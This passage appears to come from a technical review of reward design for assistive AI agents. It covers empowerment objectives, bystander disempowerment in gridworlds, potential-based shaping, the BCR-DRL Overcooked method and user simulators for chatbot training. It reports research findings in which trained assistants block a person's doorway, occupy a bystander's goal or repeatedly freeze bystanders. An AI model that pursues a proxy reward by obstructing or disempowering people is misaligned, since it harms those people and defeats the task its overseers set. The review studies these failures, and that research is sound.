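| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91 | 39 | 5 | 69 |

The contrastive agent scored highest on all three layouts, although it was never given the score. However, an assistant moving at random did nearly as well in Asymmetric Advantages, which suggests that the cloned human was earning most of the points. In Coordination Ring, the contrastive agent's 8.4 points amount to less than half a soup per game. Loo and colleagues' agents, which learned from task reward, scored more than ten times as much there with a different cloned human, although the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. The study doesn't include an agent trained on task reward with the same human model, which would have shown how much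 useful help the empowerment agent failed to give.

In an example game in Coordination Ring, the trained agent waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Filling a second pot that was already nearly full would probably have produced a soup sooner. The agent instead followed the human's lead, which gave the human's action more effect on what happened next.

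### When more empowerment means more reward for the person

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well the person does by their own standards:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/*e*) × person's average reward.

Here *e* is about 2.718. The person's reward is averaged over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably they choose actions that serve their goal. If β is 10, an effective empowerment of 1 nat guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 4 nats guarantees at least 0.54.

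The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, so no state is more likely than another to be what they want.
- Every state is reachable under some pair of policies for the person and the agent.
- The person is noisily rational. They choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value of the action), so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen.
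- The later states are far enough in the future.

The proof relies heavily on the last assumption. A single step rarely has a lasting physical effect, so an action carries information about the distant future mainly by revealing a goal that the person will keep pursuing. Random actions reveal no goal. If someone's actions reveal a lot about their goal, those actions must serve it better than random ones would, which connects empowerment to reward.

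The theorem gives a minimum for the person's average reward, and raising that minimum doesn't always raise the reward itself. An agent could increase effective empowerment from 1 to 4 nats while the person's average reward fell from 0.9 to 0.6, and the inequality would hold throughout. The theorem also doesn't specify how distant the later states must be. The discount factor γ sets this distance, and the theorem holds when γ is close enough to 1. The researchers used 0.9 by default.

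The assumption about goals is the hardest to accept. A kitchen has thousands of possible arrangements of onions and plates on counters, but people want soup, and hardly anyone wants a particular arrangement for its own sake. Suppose an agent can install one of two control panels for a person. One has a switch that chooses between two meals, which gives the person 1 bit of control. The other has ten switches that each turn a coloured light on or off, which gives 10 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment installs the second panel, so someone who only wanted dinner gets nothing. The theorem allows this because it assumes the person is equally likely to want any pattern of lights.

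*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) proves that in some environments, the interface with the most empowerment leaves every one of the person's possible goals out of reach, and that the shortfall grows without limit as the number of irrelevant things to control increases. Measuring only the person's control over their goals doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rewired interface can score the same as a working one. If the agent swaps the labels on the two meal buttons, the person gets the wrong meal, but their choice still determines which meal they get, so the measure is still 1 bit.

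Empowerment can also conflict with a goal the person has freely chosen. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child, which an assistant shouldn't try to prevent even though it leaves the family with fewer places to go on holiday.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by goals instead. For each goal that a person might have, a human model gives the probability that they would reach it, discounted for delay. The person's power is

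log₂ (sum over goals of the probability squared).

Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals scores 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes two reliable options count for more than four that each work half the time.

This measure takes human error into account. A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but people choose badly when they have too many. For a noisily rational person, the best number of options under this measure is about exp(β) − 1, or about six when β is 2. Swapping buttons also lowers the measure if the human model reflects that the person doesn't know about the swap. The work is theoretical and explicitly depends on a model of how people behave given each possible goal.

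### What stands in for the person

In Myers and colleagues' method, the agent doesn't need to know the person's goal or assume that the person pursues one rationally. The paper describes the method as working without a human model, but the training procedure takes the human's policy as an input. The agent learns by trial and error from games with that policy, and the networks must be given each human action. Few people would play that many games, so a cloned model took the person's place in the Overcooked experiments. The trained networks are also specific to that partner, because what follows an action depends on what the person does next.

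The other estimates also rely on a model of the person. The variance substitute assumes someone who presses buttons at random. Such a person would readily wander into a dangerous corner that real people avoid, so the agent may keep open routes that nobody takes.

For coding assistants, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use a language model. The idea is that an assistant should write the parts of a program that anyone could predict and leave the decisions to the programmer. The method works like this:

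1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the rest of the text is, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that much and then stop.

The programmer's effective empowerment is the mutual information between their next token and the later text, which can't be larger than the entropy of that token. If the next token is almost certain, the programmer has almost no effective empowerment while typing it, so little is lost if the assistant types it instead. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much empowerment. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program.

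In simulated tests, another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, played the programmer. With one small assistant model, the training more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Gemma had also written the programs used in training, which may have favoured the method, but the results were similar when a different model played the programmer.

Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained version of the same model that could suggest at most 20 tokens. Seventy-eight per cent said they would rather use the trained one (*p* = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made shorter suggestions and fewer of them, about 208 per person against 333, so people may simply have liked being interrupted less. Ellis and colleagues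 also trained assistants to make short suggestions of fixed or random length, but tested those only with simulated programmers. Testing them with people would have helped to show whether participants preferred the trained assistant because its suggestions were better or because it interrupted them less.

### When helping one person disempowers another

All these methods support only one person's options, and the agent treats anyone else present as part of the environment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how helping one person (the "user") affects a bystander who shares the same space. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't arrange their own work.

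They define bystander disempowerment by comparing two assistants in the same environment:

disempowerment = bystander's effective empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's effective empowerment with the trained assistant.

Both terms are totals over a whole game, with later steps discounted. A positive result means the trained assistant has left the bystander with less control. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

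Their theorem says when this happens. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the discounted number of extra times that the trained assistant chooses such actions. If everything else the assistant does differently benefits the bystander by at most ε in total, the bystander loses out whenever

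η × δ > ε.

For example, ten extra trade-offs that each take 0.2 bits from the bystander add up to a loss of 2 bits, more than the 1.5 bits gained elsewhere. This is close to simple arithmetic, but it shows that the assistant has to choose a harmful option repeatedly, not just have it available, to leave the bystander worse off overall. In a typical case, the assistant can close a narrow passage, which gives the user more control but leaves the bystander with fewer places to go.

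To measure how often disempowerment occurs, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of computer-generated gridworlds. In the main experiment, a user and a bystander each walk to a goal on a five-by-five board with boxes and walls in the way, score a point and get a new goal. The assistant's reward is either the user's empowerment or the user's progress towards an inferred goal, and includes nothing for the bystander. Each row of the table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

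| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of reward made no significant difference when the assistant had to walk around and move boxes by hand, but it made a large difference for the other two assistants, which were more capable. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. An empowerment assistant that can move any box has many ways to help the user, so it may not need the ones that hurt the bystander.

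Recorded games from the worst layouts show how the harm happened. An assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the game. Another made a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

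The 96% figure comes from the last kind of assistant when its reward was the user's inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements made the user's progress less certain, and that freezing the bystander removed this uncertainty. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because the program estimated empowerment by simulating three steps ahead with everyone moving at random, which already allowed for an erratic bystander. The formal definition of empowerment uses people's actual behaviour, and the users and bystanders in these games walked straight to their goals. The low figure of 27% may therefore depend on an inaccurate human model, and a better model could raise or lower it.

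The percentages also depend on the reference assistant. A random assistant sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering, even though it causes no loss compared with an assistant that does nothing. In the last row, the random assistant can freeze people and presumably sometimes does, which makes it an easier standard to beat. The percentages are evidence that the harm is common in cramped spaces and depends on the reward, but they don't estimate how often a real assistant would cause it.

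Yang and colleagues tested only one remedy, which was to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried it on 110 other layouts, in which players had to collect a key before entering the goal. The ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also scored more points, but the user scored significantly fewer. The method requires knowing what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder as more people share the space.

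A plain sum still allows the assistant to sacrifice one person for another. If the user and the bystander each have 1 bit, the total is 2, and an assistant that takes the bystander's bit away and raises the user to 5 bits increases the total to 5. Heitzig and Potham propose a total that prevents this:

group power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × that person's power)).

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the person with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a group power of 0. If one of them drops to zero bits, group power is negative however much the other gains, so the assistant can't gain from the exchange. With more people, ξ has to be larger to give the same protection, because otherwise several people's gains could outweigh one person's loss. Nobody has yet tested this formula with real users and bystanders. Someone also still has to decide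 how much of the user's benefit is worth giving up for everyone else.

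## Setting the weight of the added reward and phasing it out

An agent trained on two rewards trades one against the other, and the weight sets the exchange rate. In

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward,

a β of 2 means that the agent will give up as much as 2 points of task reward for 1 more unit of intrinsic reward. If β is too small, the added reward makes no difference. If it is too large, the agent neglects the job.

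### The weight at which blocking pays

When the intrinsic reward favours a harmful action, the agent switches to that action once β passes

task reward lost by switching ÷ intrinsic reward gained by switching.

In the doorway example, the team averages 0.6 when the agent fetches something and 0 when it blocks the human. An agent that chooses its three actions equally often gets 0.237 nats of influence reward for fetching and 0.624 for blocking. Fetching is then worth 0.6 + 0.237β and blocking is worth 0.624β, so blocking overtakes at

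β = 0.6 / (0.624 − 0.237) ≈ 1.55.

If the agent is instead rewarded for low entropy in the human's response, the threshold is 0.6 / (0.898 − 0.394) ≈ 1.19, using the earlier figures.

The entropy reward for an action stays the same however often the agent takes it. The best policy therefore never blocks below 1.19 and always blocks above it. The influence reward for blocking starts at 1.76 nats, against 0.05 for fetching, and falls as the agent blocks more often. Occasional blocking therefore already pays once β is above about 0.35, and beyond that the best policy is a mixture:

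| β on the influence reward | Share of rounds in which the best policy blocks | Team's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or less | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.44 |
| 1.55 | 33% | 0.40 |
| Very large | 48% | 0.31 |

So 1.55 isn't a safe upper limit. With β at 1, the team has already lost about a quarter of its score.

The thresholds also depend on units. Measuring influence in bits instead of nats lowers the threshold of 1.55 to 1.08, and giving 20 points for success instead of 1 raises it from 1.55 to 31. Longer games require comparing total rewards, because a bonus of 0.5 at every step adds up to 20 points, the reward for one soup, in 40 steps. A designer who copies β from a published study therefore has to check the size of both rewards first.

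### Weights that researchers have used

Jaques and colleagues tuned the weight of the influence reward, β, along with their other training settings. When the program read the partners' networks directly, the best β was 0.146 in Cleanup and 0.224 in Harvest. With a learned model of the other agents it was 0.620 and 2.521, and with messages it was 2.752 and 4.825. The largest is 33 times the smallest. Part of the spread comes from how influence was measured, since the two smallest weights were used with measures other than KL divergence. The message weights can also be large without much risk, because the policy that controls movement never receives the influence reward.

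Ma and colleagues avoided searching for β by setting it to 1 divided by the number of values in an agent's observation. The total prediction error tends to grow with the number of values to predict, and dividing by that number offsets the growth. They found that this rule worked well across their tasks.

Most studies keep the weight β fixed and tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even situations in one game. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews work on several kinds of exploration bonus and finds that none of it fully answers how the weight should change during training.

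### Potential-based shaping

One kind of bonus never changes which policy is best, whatever its weight. The idea came from failures like one that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal by rewarding it for riding towards the goal, but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few positions in a line. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat them forever.

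Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by giving each state of the game a number, its potential Φ, and paying the agent for changes in potential:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state).

γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example, with no discounting, a step back now carries an extra penalty of 3 points, which cancels the 3 points for the step forward.

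The same cancellation happens over a whole game. With later rewards discounted, the bonuses in a three-step game add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero when the game ends, only −Φ₀ remains. It depends only on where the game started, so it shifts every policy's total equally and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This is true even if all the potentials are multiplied by a large β.

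Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus. But the agent can't raise its total by looping. The result also holds for potentials that change during training, as long as each step's bonus uses the old potential for the current state and the updated one for the next state.

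*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) stresses that the potential has to be zero at the end of a game, even when the game ends because time runs out. This matters in Overcooked, where games usually stop after 400 timesteps. If the program leaves the final potential in place, the agent gains by finishing in a high-potential state, and it might spend the last few seconds getting into position instead of serving a soup.

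Ng and his co-authors also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all of them. For example, in the two-job kitchen, a plain bonus for fetching the plate is harmless as long as the human usually fetches onions.

### What a wrong human model does to a potential

In this example, the agent in the two-job kitchen makes its choice in two steps. It first walks to the plates or the onions, then fetches what is there. The human fetches onions 70% of the time, but the human model predicts 20%. The designer uses the model to reward the agent for going where the human probably won't be, so the agent gets 0.2 for going to the plates and 0.8 for going to the onions. In one version the agent keeps this bonus, while in the other the same numbers are used as potentials, with the potential set to zero at the start and the end.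 The values in the table assume that β is 1 and that there is no discounting.

| Agent's choice | Task reward | Total with the plain bonus | Potential-based bonus for walking, then fetching | Total with the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2, then −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Onions | 0.3 | 1.1 | +0.8, then −0.8 | 0.3 |

With the plain bonus, the model's error makes onions the best choice, and the team's score falls from 0.7 to 0.3. With the potential, the plate remains the best choice. The error still does some harm, because walking towards the onions immediately earns the agent a reward of 0.8. The agent will probably go there at first, and it has to learn from experience that it loses the 0.8 on the next step.

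In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, given the same experience, a learner with the potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it whose estimates started out higher by the potential Φ. A wrong human model therefore only gives the agent bad initial estimates. If these are too low, however, the time the agent needs to reach its goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

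A perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential, the true value of every square, on a 25-by-25 board. The agent soon found a good route when its estimates started at zero, but it still hadn't settled after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

Overcooked agents use neural networks instead of tables of estimates, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence also holds for networks. The best policy stays the same, but training may end before the agent finds it.

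The guarantee covers only the reward formula. If the faulty human model is also used to simulate the human during training, the agent learns what works with that model, and no choice of potential corrects this.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that when both players are learning, potential-based bonuses preserve the game's Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which neither player gains by changing alone. The two-job kitchen has one equilibrium where the agent always takes the plate and another where the human does. A bonus could still make two learners more likely to settle on one of these equilibria, and a new human partner might be used to the other.

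### Which rewards lack this form

The rewards for influence, stability, prediction, predictability, joint effects and empowerment all lack it. The reward that Yu and colleagues gave for helping with a tomato soup also lacks it, because the agent keeps the 10 points. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns of the same problem with intrinsic rewards in general.

The closest exception is the message reward from Chen, Lin and colleagues, which rewards a speaker for raising the probability that listeners should assign to the right answer. Over a conversation, most of the changes cancel, so the rewards add up to the overall rise in that probability. Because the final potential isn't zero, the reward favours conversations that end with listeners closer to the truth.

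A designer could turn an empowerment reward into a potential by setting Φ to the person's estimated empowerment in each state. The agent would then earn a bonus for opening a door and lose it for closing the door. This keeps the bonus from changing which policies are best for the task, but it makes the empowerment reward useless when the person's goal is unknown. There is then no task reward, so every policy earns the same total, and the agent has no reason to open the door rather than leave it shut.

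The method in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) can also convert almost any other bonus. It gives the bonus as usual, then subtracts the accumulated amount at the end of the game. The deduction has to make up for discounting, so it can become very large in long games. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 point at step 100 of a 400-step game requires a deduction of about 20 points at the end, as much as the reward for delivering a soup.

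*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this method and two other safe ones on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game where task reward is extremely rare. None of the three beat an agent with an ordinary, unconverted curiosity bonus, but the paper's new method did. It leaves the bonus alone unless the bonus would change which action is best, and then adjusts it just enough to prevent that. It checks this using the agent's estimates of future task reward, which are likely to be poor early in training. Montezuma's Revenge has only one player, so it is still unknown whether the method helps when the agent has a partner.

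### Fading the bonus out

The simpler remedy is to reduce β to zero before training ends. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, do this with two separate sets of estimates, one for future task reward and one for future bonus. The agent picks the action with the highest

task estimate + ξ × bonus estimate,

where ξ falls from 1 to 0. The task estimates never include the bonus, so once ξ reaches zero the agent acts on task reward alone. In their experiments, agents learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy with misleading advice. An earlier method had converted arbitrary advice into a potential that changed during training. Behboudian and colleagues showed that it could alter the best policy after all, and that correcting the error removed its speed advantage.

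Choosing when to stop using the added reward is harder. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that with a fixed schedule, the agent wastes training time on bad advice and may lose good advice too soon.

Many agents have a single policy trained on the sum of both rewards, with no separate task estimates to fall back on. Once the weight is zero, such an agent receives the true reward, but this doesn't undo what it learned before. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) states this limit for its own bonus. In the doorway example, suppose an agent is rewarded for low entropy, with a β that starts at 2 and fades to zero. While β is above 1.19, the agent learns to block in every round. Fetching becomes the better choice once β drops below 1.19, but an agent that has stopped trying to fetch won't discover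 this. Keeping β below the threshold from the start avoids the problem, if the designer knows roughly what the threshold is.

Some methods instead start with a low weight and raise it. Jaques and colleagues increased the weight of the influence reward gradually, over 20 to 350 million steps, and didn't phase it out. A low initial weight makes sense when agents are still learning to predict one another, because rewards computed from poor early predictions are also poor. A human model fitted before training doesn't need this warm-up. *ICPO* (2025), a method for training language models, uses an intrinsic reward that favours responses to which the model assigns low probability. It raises the weight of this reward until 40% of the way through training and then lowers it. Early on, it is hard to tell which unlikely responses are worth learning, and by the end most of the remaining ones may be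 noise.

### BCR-DRL, a reward based on a cloned human's moves

Hao and colleagues combine several of these choices in BCR-DRL, their Overcooked method with a cloned human as practice partner. The reward at each step has three parts:

total = κ_E × task reward + κ_A × variety bonus + κ_H × human-based bonus.

The three κ weights change during training.

The variety bonus depends only on the agent's own policy π:

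variety bonus = λ_A × |log π(action)|.

An agent that gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would earn 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats for them, so the rarest action pays most. Hao and colleagues contrast this with "traditional" entropy rewards of −*p* log *p*, which come to 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 for the same actions. But those figures already take into account how often the agent chooses each action. Averaging the variety bonus in the same way gives

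0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.80 nats,

which is also the sum of the three entropy terms. On average, then, the variety bonus is the ordinary entropy bonus, a standard way to stop an agent from settling on one action too early.

The bonus grows logarithmically as actions become rarer, although they also describe this effect as "exponential amplification". The bonus for an action of probability 0.05 is 4.3 times the bonus for one of probability 0.5, rising to 7.6 times at 0.005 and 11 times at 0.0005. Each tenfold drop in probability adds the same amount, about 3.3 times the bonus at 0.5, whereas exponential growth would multiply the bonus each time. The formula also gives the same bonus to a rare action that completes a soup and an equally rare one that walks into a wall.

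The human-based bonus compares the actual situation with the counterfactual one in which the human makes the same move and the agent stays idle:

human-based bonus = λ_H × |log [π(action in the actual situation) / π(action in the human-only situation)]|.

Both probabilities in the formula come from the agent's policy, and the human model supplies only the move. One advantage over the influence reward is that the program doesn't have to predict how people would respond to things the agent didn't do. Using only the agent's probabilities also means that the bonus doesn't measure whether the agent anticipated the human or whether the human gained anything.

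If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the logarithm of their ratio is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and swapping them changes only its sign. The agent's action could be fetching the plate that the human needs or stepping into the doorway. A policy earns the bonus for any difference from the human-only case, helpful or not, and only the task reward favours helpful differences.

### How the weights change during training

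After each epoch, which is a batch of practice games followed by an update, the program divides the previous epoch's average for each reward by the latest average. It then applies a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each ratio and divides by the total, so that the three results add up to 1. Finally it multiplies them by 3. If both bonuses stay level, the weights come out as follows:

| Average task reward since the last epoch | Weight on task reward | Weight on each bonus |
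|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Doubled | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Halved | 1.73 | 0.64 |

The formula raises the weight of a falling reward and lowers the weight of a rising one, although Hao and colleagues intend it to give more weight to whichever reward is least stable. For example, when the agent suddenly gets better at making soup, the task reward counts for less in the next epoch.

The larger change is that both bonuses drop to zero and the task reward gets a weight of 1 after 100 epochs in Cramped Room, 150 in Asymmetric Advantages and 300 in Coordination Ring. Hao and colleagues chose these points from the training curves for each layout, and they report that the method is sensitive to the timing. In Cramped Room, stopping the bonuses at 150 epochs instead of 100 lowered the score.

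The size of the variety bonus helps explain why. Its coefficient λ_A is 1 in the first two layouts. An agent that picks among the six actions at random has an entropy of ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats, so by the published formula it would collect about 717 points over a 400-step game, the equivalent of 36 soups. That gives an agent a strong reason to keep acting unpredictably until the bonus stops.

The human-based bonus is much smaller. Its coefficient is 0.02 in those layouts, so the 0.69 in the example above adds about 0.014 points to a step. In Coordination Ring, the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.01.

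### What the experiments found

Hao and colleagues compared three agents on the three layouts. The first received only the task reward, the second also received the influence reward from Jaques and colleagues, and the third used the full method. All three trained with cloned human models from the 2019 Overcooked study and were tested with separate models. Each result is based on 5 training runs and 2,000 test games.

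- In Cramped Room, the full method scored about 20% more than the other agents, both in training and in testing.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, it scored higher and also learned faster, reaching 90% of its final level after about 130 epochs instead of 210. This is the 38% improvement in sample efficiency that the paper reports.
- In Coordination Ring, it gained little. Hao and colleagues suggest that the space is so confined that an agent explores it well without a bonus.

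The two headline figures thus come from different layouts, and neither describes the method's typical effect.

The agent with the influence reward did much worse than the others in the Asymmetric Advantages tests, and its scores varied more in Coordination Ring. Hao and colleagues attribute the drop to testing with a different human model from the one used in practice. That is plausible, since an agent can learn to provoke reactions that are specific to its practice partner. But this agent was trained without the changing weights or the cut-off, so it received the influence reward until the end of training. The comparison therefore doesn't show which reward is better. A fair comparison would require switching off the influence reward at the same epoch as the other reward.

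The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, also suggest that the schedule helps. Without the softmax weights and the cut-off, the agent in Cramped Room did about as well as with the full method at first but became unstable after about 100 epochs. In Asymmetric Advantages it fell behind late in training, and in Coordination Ring the difference was small. Because the researchers removed the weights and the cut-off together, the cut-off alone might account for the benefit.

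The other ablation removed both bonuses, leaving only the task reward. No ablation tested the variety bonus without the human-based one. Because the human-based bonus is so small, most of the improvement could come from an ordinary entropy bonus that stops at a well-chosen time, rather than from information about people. Training one more agent with λ_H set to zero and everything else the same would test this.

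Hao and colleagues also tried the method in a game where two players uncover every square of a grid. The simulated human moved at random, once every ten timesteps. Players earned 2 points for each new square and 20 for finishing the board, and lost points for revisiting squares or bumping into things. The full method again scored highest. But a partner who moves at random gives the agent little to anticipate, and a bonus for varied actions could help in an exploration game with any partner.

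## Simulated users as a source of reward for conversational assistants

Overcooked adds 20 points whenever a cook serves a soup, but most conversations with an assistant have no such score. Someone who asks for help with a blog post may leave pleased, disappointed or misled, and the transcript often doesn't show which. To train an assistant by reinforcement learning, a developer needs someone for it to talk to and a way to score the result.

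A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. A typical training run repeats these steps:

1. The program gives the simulator a goal, such as making an email more polite. The assistant doesn't see the goal.
2. The simulator and the assistant take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit.
3. The program scores the conversation.
4. Training compares several conversations from the same starting point and favours the replies in the higher-scoring ones.

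The human model that simulates the user can also score the conversation, which makes it the source of the reward. Otherwise, a separate judge model reads the conversation and scores it, and the human model is only a practice partner. In both cases, the score usually replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. The developer then can't fade the score out towards the end of training, because the assistant would have no reward left to learn from.

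### Assistants that differ only in their simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained several copies of a small assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, changing only the simulator. Each copy had about 100,000 conversations of up to five exchanges. Two judge models, which could see the user's goal, scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and the average of their scores was the reward.

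All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-players, in which the model followed written instructions to act like a user who makes little effort and occasional mistakes. The basic version invented every message. The second began with a real person's opening message and invented the rest. The third also began with a real opening message, but acted out a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

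The fourth was a simulator that Suh and colleagues fitted by behaviour cloning to the users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. It also started from real opening messages.

They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. Each request comes with a checklist of about 11 requirements, and three judge models that were not used in training checked which ones a reply met. An assistant wins a comparison if it meets more requirements than its opponent, and a tie counts as half a win.

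| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fitted to real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fitted simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the checklists. There was no significant difference in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, whereas open-ended writing depends on responding to what the user wants.

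### The study with 283 people

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person picked a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and worked on it with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. At every turn they saw the two replies side by side and chose one to continue the conversation.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
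|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against trained with basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training an assistant through 100,000 conversations with the basic role-player produced no improvement that people could detect. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fitted simulator as natural and attentive to context, though some found it too long or too literary. They found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

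The same judges supplied the reward for every assistant, so the study tests the human model as a practice partner and not as a source of reward. Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that, in Overcooked, practice with a model fitted to real people transfers better to people. The study extends that finding to conversation.

The comparison with people also used only the weakest role-player. That role-player invents its opening messages, while the fitted simulator starts from real ones, so some of the difference may come from the openings alone. On WildBench, adding real openings to the role-player narrowed the 7.9-point gap between them by 3.0 points. A study with people that included the persona version would show more clearly what fitting the later messages adds. The assistants were very small by current standards, and all the tasks were in English.

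### Larger simulators and unfamiliar simulators

A more capable language model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. Suh and colleagues rebuilt the persona role-player with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Assistants trained with these versions beat the untrained assistant 60.0% and 63.3% of the time on WildBench, compared with 61.3% for the original role-player. With fitted simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluent messages, but that fluency doesn't make them more like real users' messages, whereas a larger fitted simulator imitates real users more accurately.

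They conclude that size helps fitted simulators but not role-players, though the contrast is a little less sharp. The assistant trained with the newer 32-billion-parameter role-player beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion-parameter role-player 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so size may help role-players slightly. Among the fitted simulators, only the largest produced a clear improvement.

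They also paired each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. The scores below are the training judges' marks, rescaled to 100. Some simulators are more cooperative than others, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
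| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to different, mostly later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fitted simulator did best in every row, including with role-players it had not encountered in training. When the fitted simulator played the user, that assistant's lead over the one trained with the real-opening role-player grew over the conversation.

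Suh and colleagues suggest using this kind of test as a cheap substitute for a study with people. The test identified the best assistant but exaggerated the benefit of training. Even with the fitted simulators, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people preferred it only half the time. This is possibly because the judges were the same as in training. Changing the simulator can reveal whether an assistant has adapted too closely to its partner, but not to its judges.

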